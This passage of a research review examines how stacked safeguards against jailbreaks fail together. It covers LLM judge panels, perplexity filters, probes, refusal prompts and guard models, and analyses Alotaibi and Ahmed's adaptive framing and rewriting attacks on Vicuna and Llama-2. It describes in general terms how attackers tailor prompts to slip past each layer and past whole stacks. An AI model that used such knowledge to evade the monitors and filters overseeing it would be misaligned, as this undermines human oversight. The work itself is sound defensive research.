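*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the overlap between nine judges from seven model families. Ghanem and Al-Bander's beta factor of 0.46 comes from this panel. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

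The judges were wrong 28% to 36% of the time, and the average correlation (phi) between their errors was 0.39. At these error rates, when one judge is wrong, another is wrong about 59% of the time, compared with 32% if their errors were independent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and two similar tests gave 2.4 and 2.5.

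Kohli's conclusion that adding judges beyond the first five brings almost no benefit applies to majority votes, not to stacks. The best single judge was wrong on 282 items, while all nine were wrong on only 51. If one correct judge were enough, using all nine would cut misses by more than 80%, even though their errors overlap this much. False alarms would increase, since any one of the nine judges could block a harmless request.

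The task also differed from detecting attacks. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose.

### Shared difficulty or shared weakness?

Judges might miss the same inputs because some inputs are hard for any safeguard, or because language models share particular weaknesses. Yang looked for one such weakness by flagging 65 harmful actions that contained encoded or indirect commands. If disguised text fooled all the judges in the same way, pairs of judges should have missed these actions together more often than they missed other actions together, but they did so less often. No pair had more than three joint misses among the flagged actions, so the test could have detected only a strong effect.

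Yang's estimates of how much difficulty contributes to the judges' overlap vary with the layers used to measure it.

| Layers used to measure difficulty | Share explained, referrals as stops | Share explained, referrals as misses |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 54% | 62% |
| The other two judges and the rules | 32% | 48% |

Adding the rules lowers the estimate because the inputs they miss poorly predict which inputs are hard for judges. Yang concludes that the data aren't enough to determine the share.

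Kohli found that difficulty played a much smaller role. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, 22 percentage points below the accuracy predicted for independent judges, and difficulty explained only 7% of that gap. Dividing the items into ten levels of difficulty instead of three raised that share to 14%.

The two studies define difficulty differently, which could explain much of the disagreement. Kohli treats an item as difficult if people disagree about it. Yang's calculation treats an action as difficult if it confuses every judge, even if a person would recognise the danger at once. A weakness that all language models share would therefore count as difficulty in Yang's estimate and as unexplained overlap in Kohli's.

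## Does overlap between single layers predict the stack under attack?

Fixed sets of inputs can show how much two layers' misses overlap, but an attacker who meets a new layer will change the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether overlap between single layers still predicts what happens to the stack when the attacker adapts. They let an automated attacker adapt to each of seven safeguards separately, then attacked the assembled stack and compared the results. The study first appeared in August 2026, and a revision in November replaced most of its results.

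### What counts as failing together

An attacker can word one harmful request in countless ways, so it isn't obvious what it means for two layers to fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities:

- **Shared requests.** The attacker takes on each layer alone, with prompts tailored to it. The tester counts the requests that got a harmful answer past both.
- **Shared prompts.** Both layers face identical prompts, and the tester counts the prompts that beat both. The conditional bypass rate belongs here.
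- **The assembled-stack breach rate.** The attacker faces the whole stack.

Two layers tested separately can fail on exactly the same requests, even if none of the successful prompts would get past both layers together. Suppose layer A rejects improbable text, layer B recognises harmful meaning, and an attacker has ten harmful requests. The attacker gets six requests past A alone by writing fluent prompts, and the same six past B alone by garbling the text. Counted by request, the overlap is total. But when the tester runs each successful prompt against the other layer, A stops all the garbled prompts and B stops all the fluent ones.

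Neither result shows how the attacker would do against A and B together. There may be no prompt that reads fluently and also hides its meaning from B, or there may be one for each of the six requests. If the layers only block or pass prompts, any prompt that gets past the stack also gets past each layer alone, so an attacker who never overlooked a working prompt could get at most six requests answered. Real attackers overlook working prompts, so an attacker can get more than six requests answered in a test of the assembled stack.

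### Seven safeguards and two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed used two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. They made Vicuna the main target because it refuses less often, and a tester can't measure overlap between layers that never fail. They took the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

Their main attack placed fluent framing sentences before each request and searched for combinations that made the model more likely to comply. A second attack used a language model that read the target's replies and rewrote the request. Both attacks took account of the safeguard they faced. Attacks on a protected model started from prompts that the same search had produced against the unprotected one. The researchers ran each attack with three random seeds.

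The table gives the share of attempts on Vicuna that drew a harmful answer.

| Safeguard | Framing attack | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Check for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% |
| Probe on a middle layer of the model | 73% | 21% |
| Probe on an early layer of the model | 75% | 21% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
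| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model, which classifies prompts and answers | 3% | 19% |

The rewriting attack typically tried 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the framing attack, which probably explains most of its lower success rate. Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference against the framing attack.

### Two runs of the same attack already agree

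The search is partly random, so each run breaks a slightly different set of requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much runs agree by comparing three runs of the framing attack on unprotected Vicuna. The three pairs of runs had phi values of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, or 0.62 on average. A pair of safeguards must have a phi above this baseline before anyone can attribute their overlap to the safeguards.

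No pair's phi was clearly above the baseline. Excluding the guard model leaves six safeguards, which form 15 pairs with phi from 0.49 to 0.65. Only five pairs exceeded the baseline, by at most 0.026, while the baseline itself varied by 0.094 between pairs of runs. A typical 95% interval for one pair was 0.34 wide. Without the baseline for comparison, the phi values would suggest that the safeguards share serious weaknesses.

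The six pairs that include the guard model had much lower phi values, from 0.01 to 0.11. These pairs look diverse only because the guard model rarely failed. When one safeguard fails on 3% of requests and another on 72%, phi can't exceed about 0.11, even if every request that gets past the first also gets past the second.

The safeguards still don't fail independently. A phi near 0.6 is far from zero, so multiplying two safeguards' breach rates would badly underestimate how often an attack breaches both. But the experiment doesn't show that the overlap comes from anything specific to the particular pair.

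I find the result less surprising given that five of the six safeguards barely changed the breach rate. Attacking any two of those five is much like attacking the bare model twice, so phi for those ten of the 15 pairs should be close to the baseline whatever the safeguards' mechanisms. The other five pairs include the vote over altered copies, which did have an effect, and their phi is somewhat lower (0.49 to 0.55). But two runs against that safeguard agreed at only 0.42, so the lower values may reflect an erratic safeguard rather than different weaknesses.

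Grading errors explain little of the disagreement between runs. When the grader marked the same answers twice, the two sets of marks had a phi of 0.93.

### How much difficulty explains

The baseline is high because some requests are much easier to get answered than others, which is the shared difficulty of Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Alotaibi and Ahmed scored each request's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded without a safeguard. They then calculated the partial correlation, which is the correlation left between two safeguards' records after allowing for difficulty:

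partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AD × r_BD) / √[(1 − r_AD²)(1 − r_BD²)]

Here r_AB is the correlation between the two records, and r_AD and r_BD are their correlations with difficulty. If two records correlate at 0.585 and each correlates with difficulty at 0.7, the partial correlation is (0.585 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.19.

On Vicuna, adjusting for request difficulty reduced the average association over the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. A second method gave a drop of 83%. It modeled the log-odds of a breach as the sum of one number for the safeguard and one for the request, and the request numbers had a standard deviation of 2.73. At that spread, a safeguard that fails half the time on an average request would fail about 6% of the time on a request one standard deviation harder and 94% of the time on a request one standard deviation easier.

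The 71% figure doesn't hold in other conditions. Accounting for difficulty removed only 34% of the association on Llama-2, and 48% for the rewriting attack on Vicuna. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the drop on Llama-2 to the much lower success rate there. Noise in the difficulty score probably contributed too, because the score comes from only three runs. On Llama-2, two runs against the unprotected model agreed at only 0.30, so the score is a poorer guide to which requests are hard.

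### Layers that change nothing

To measure overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard, and the bare model as a control, on the 800 prompts that the framing attacks had produced.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Prompts blocked, of 800 | Breach rate | Phi with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Check for unusual tokens | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
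| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 0 | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Vote over altered copies | 0 | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe have a phi of 1 with each other only because neither did anything.

The last column also predicts nearly all the pairwise results. If layer A changes nothing, its phi with layer B must equal B's phi with no safeguard. In 18 of the 21 pairs, at most one safeguard alters what the model generates. For those pairs, the smaller of the two values in the last column was within 0.04 of the pair's actual phi. The pairwise figures therefore added almost nothing to what a tester could learn by testing each layer separately.

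Conditional bypass rates need the same control. The improbable-text filter passed all 800 prompts, and the guard model passed 14 of them, so the guard model's conditional bypass rate given the filter is 14 in 800, the same as its single-layer rate. The dependence ratio is therefore 1, as it would be for two independent layers. Counting bypasses can make an inactive layer look perfectly independent, even though two inactive layers look perfectly correlated when breaches are counted.

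The vote over altered copies raises another difficulty because it changes the answer instead of blocking the prompt. The published rates and phi imply that about 70% of the prompts that worked on the bare model also worked behind the vote. They also imply that about a fifth of the prompts that failed on the bare model succeeded behind the vote, which couldn't happen with a layer that only blocks prompts.

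Prompts tailored to one safeguard worked almost as well on the others. Excluding the guard model, the average breach rate was 71.7% on the safeguard a prompt was tailored to and 69.5% on the others. Most of the safeguards gave the attacker nothing to adapt to, so this result adds little evidence that they share weaknesses.

On Llama-2, more of the safeguards affected the outcome, and the pairwise figures were more informative. In the six pairs where both safeguards alter the model's output, predictions based on the separate layers were off by 0.155 on average. Measuring pairs is therefore more worthwhile once a tester has established that both layers have an effect.

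### Predicting the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted the assembled stack's breach rate by counting the requests that the attacker got past all of its layers when attacking them separately. They then attacked the assembled stack. The table compares the predicted and measured rates with the product of the single-layer breach rates.

| Stack | Product of single-layer rates | Requests that beat every layer separately | Assembled stack | Strongest layer alone |
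|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter and unusual-token check | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Unusual-token check and vote | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven layers | 0.4% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six layers on Llama-2 | under 0.01% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

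The count of shared requests accounts for overlap between layers. If the same requests get past every layer, the count stays high as layers are added, while the product of the single-layer bypass rates keeps shrinking. For six layers on Vicuna, using the count instead of the product raises the predicted breach rate from 14% to 47%. The assembled stack's breach rate was 57%, so the prediction is still 10 points too low after allowing for the measured overlap.

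The gap was 12, 9 and 9 percentage points in the three repeats, and chance would rarely produce a difference this large. On Llama-2, the count was too low by a factor of almost five. With all seven layers on Vicuna, there were too few breaches to tell whether the prediction differed from the result.

The error matters when deciding whether extra layers are worthwhile. Based on the count, the breach rate with six layers should have been 17 points lower than with the strongest layer alone, but it was 7 points lower. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone.

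Adding layers also made the stack refuse more harmless prompts. On 400 harmless prompts of a kind that models often refuse by mistake, the guard model alone refused 35%, while the full stack of seven layers refused all but two. The full stack had a breach rate of 2%, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Why the prediction was too low

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers that don't show up when each layer is tested separately. Interactions clearly affect false refusals, since the assembled stack refuses harmless prompts that no layer refuses on its own. I think randomness in the search better explains the gap in breaches.

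The first pair in the table is a good test because its two layers had little opportunity to interact. The improbable-text filter and the unusual-token check each blocked none of the prompts tailored to it, and neither changes what the model generates. The count was still about 7 points too low.

Running the framing attack twice on the bare model would produce the same gap. Each run succeeds on 74% of requests, and the two runs have a phi of 0.62, so the share of requests on which both succeed is

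0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

That is 7 points below the success rate of a single run, with no safeguards involved. The figure for six runs depends on how success rates vary between requests. If they follow a beta distribution with the same average and the same agreement between runs, it is about 56%, 18 points below a single run. Luck in the search is therefore more than enough to produce the 10-point gap for six layers.

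The count is too low because it includes a request only if six separate searches all succeed, while an attacker facing the assembled stack needs only one to succeed. A tester could reduce the error by attacking each layer several times and counting a request as getting past that layer if any run succeeds. With enough runs, and if the layers only block, the count would become an upper limit on the stack's breach rate. The tester still wouldn't know how far below that limit the actual rate is, so the researchers' advice to attack the assembled stack holds under either explanation.

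### Changing the attacker or the target

Only the guard model greatly reduced the framing attack's success rate, to 3%. The rewriting attack got past it 19% of the time, though it used about a thirtieth as many prompts. Of 300 attempts with each attack, 55 succeeded only by rewriting and six only by framing. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard model flags the framing sentences as a jailbreak attempt, whereas rewriting can make the request itself look harmless.

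Without any safeguard, the rewriting attack succeeded 22% of the time, so the guard model may have stopped very little of it. Attacks on protected models had a head start, though, so this comparison somewhat understates the guard model's effect. The system prompt that encourages refusal made no difference to the framing attack but had the lowest breach rate against rewriting, at 7%. A developer who tested only the framing attack might have dropped the layer that works best against rewriting.

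The result for pairs did hold up under the rewriting attack. The baseline was lower, at 0.30, but again no pair clearly exceeded it.

The vote's effect also depends on the target model. On the prompts found against unprotected Vicuna, the vote over altered copies reduced the breach rate from 76% to 54%. On the equivalent prompts for Llama-2, the rate was 15% without the vote and 17% with it. The vote relies on small alterations breaking the attack, so that the model refuses most copies. If the model gives harmful answers to most copies, the vote selects one of them.

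Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a measurement of overlap describes a particular combination of stack, attacker and target. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that depends on the attacker's harmful goals and resources, what counts as success, and how the tester combines repeated attempts. Comparing two rates is meaningful only if the underlying quantities are comparable and the tests measure them accurately.

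The number of attempts alone can greatly change a bypass rate. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, count a request as jailbroken if any attempt within a fixed budget succeeds. When they used no jailbreak technique, a Vicuna model gave harmful answers to 58% of requests within five attempts and 98% within 80. If single-layer rates come from tests with different budgets, multiplying or comparing them could therefore give almost any result.

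### What the revision corrected

The August version reported correlated failures in all 15 measurable pairs of safeguards, with phi between 0.30 and 0.75, and described the safeguards in each pair as failing on the same inputs. But each safeguard had faced prompts tailored to it, so the data could show only that the same requests could get past both safeguards, not necessarily with the same prompt.

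In the August version, the attacks on different safeguards also shared a stream of random numbers. When two safeguards neither blocked a prompt nor changed the model's output, both searches took the same steps and arrived at the same prompts. The two records could then differ only where the grading was inconsistent, so the measured overlap was exaggerated. The revision gives every search a separate seed and compares phi with the baseline from repeated attacks instead of with zero.

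In August, Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from the separate attacks that the six layers without the guard model would have a 19% breach rate, but the attack on the assembled stack never succeeded in 100 requests. They concluded that the prediction was too pessimistic. The revised experiment also reversed this finding, showing that the prediction was too optimistic.

Different blocking thresholds are a likely reason. In the August experiment, the researchers set the thresholds using the same 100 harmless prompts they later used to measure false refusals. When they set them on 805 separate instructions, the breach rate with the unusual-token check alone rose from 35% to 64%. The original, stricter thresholds probably made it much harder to find a prompt that satisfied all six layers at once. Such a prompt may still have existed, even though the search didn't find one.

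Even the revised baseline depended on the number of repeats. After two runs on Llama-2 it was 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result on Vicuna. A third run lowered the average to 0.30, and eight pairs then exceeded it. The three estimates were so far apart that the comparison on Llama-2 is inconclusive.

### Limits and follow-up work

The evidence comes from two small, old models, one set of 100 requests, and single-message attacks. Each attack followed one strategy, but a person could switch between several. The researchers tested the layers in only one order, and the results on shared prompts come from a single repeat. These results don't establish how the larger stacks around current commercial models behave.

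The labels are also uncertain. One annotator, one of the two researchers, checked 618 answers without seeing the automated grades. Most of these answers were chosen because the grader had been inconsistent or had declined to judge. The annotator counted 494 as breaches, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Using the annotator's labels raised the breach rates by up to 6 points but lowered the baseline only slightly, to 0.59. No pair without the guard model then exceeded the baseline.

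The method works worst on the strongest safeguards. On Llama-2, the guard model alone had a breach rate of 1.3%, and the seven-layer stack had no breaches in 300 attempts. With so few failures, phi is unstable or undefined. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest two quick checks before such a study: attack the bare model to confirm that some attacks succeed, and send it harmless prompts to confirm that it answers some. However, they have no solution for stacks that almost never fail.

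No other team appears to have repeated the experiment with adaptive attacks. Yang adapted the experiment's method of separating out difficulty for fixed agent actions, but that work predates the revision and cites the August version. Luo and Han tested combinations of safeguards directly, using 19 attacks and 15 defences. They found that no single defence was best everywhere and that well-chosen combinations greatly improved safety, but they didn't measure how much the layers' failures overlapped.

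### What fixed inputs can still tell a designer

A low conditional bypass rate on fixed inputs is weak evidence that the stack will hold up under attack, because attackers look for inputs that beat every layer. Yang warns developers not to treat apparent independence on a fixed set as protection against an attacker who targets the layers' shared misses.

A layer's bypass rate on a fixed set of prompts can be a poor guide to its bypass rate under an adaptive attack. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests to Vicuna, and the guard model blocked 98. Against prompts that the framing attack had adapted to each of them, the probe blocked none and the guard model still blocked 96.

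High conditional bypass rates are more informative than low ones. If B misses 40% of the known prompts that get past A, an attacker can reuse those prompts, and adapting them can only help. Alotaibi and Ahmed similarly advise treating diversity measured with a weak attacker as an upper bound. A designer can therefore reject a second layer because it misses most of the first layer's known bypasses, but shouldn't accept one merely because it catches them.

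Fixed inputs also remain appropriate when nobody is adapting to the stack. An AI agent that deletes a database by mistake isn't searching for a command that every layer will miss, and many people who misuse chatbots probably copy a published jailbreak without improving it. In these cases, a conditional bypass rate on a representative set of inputs directly estimates how well the second layer backs up the first.

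Using overlap to choose between layers is harder to justify. The August version recommended selecting layers whose failures overlap least and then testing the assembled stack, and Yang gives similar advice. The revision still recommends testing the assembled stack, but it reports that the differences in overlap between pairs were too small and noisy to identify which safeguards were near-substitutes.

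Selection may still work in some cases. Most of the safeguards in the experiment had no effect on the main attack, so there was little real diversity to find. Yang's data showed a much larger contrast between pairing two language-model judges and pairing one judge with text-matching rules, and that contrast reappeared when the judges changed. I would use fixed inputs to screen out inactive layers and obvious duplicates, then choose among the rest by testing each assembled stack against more than one kind of attack.
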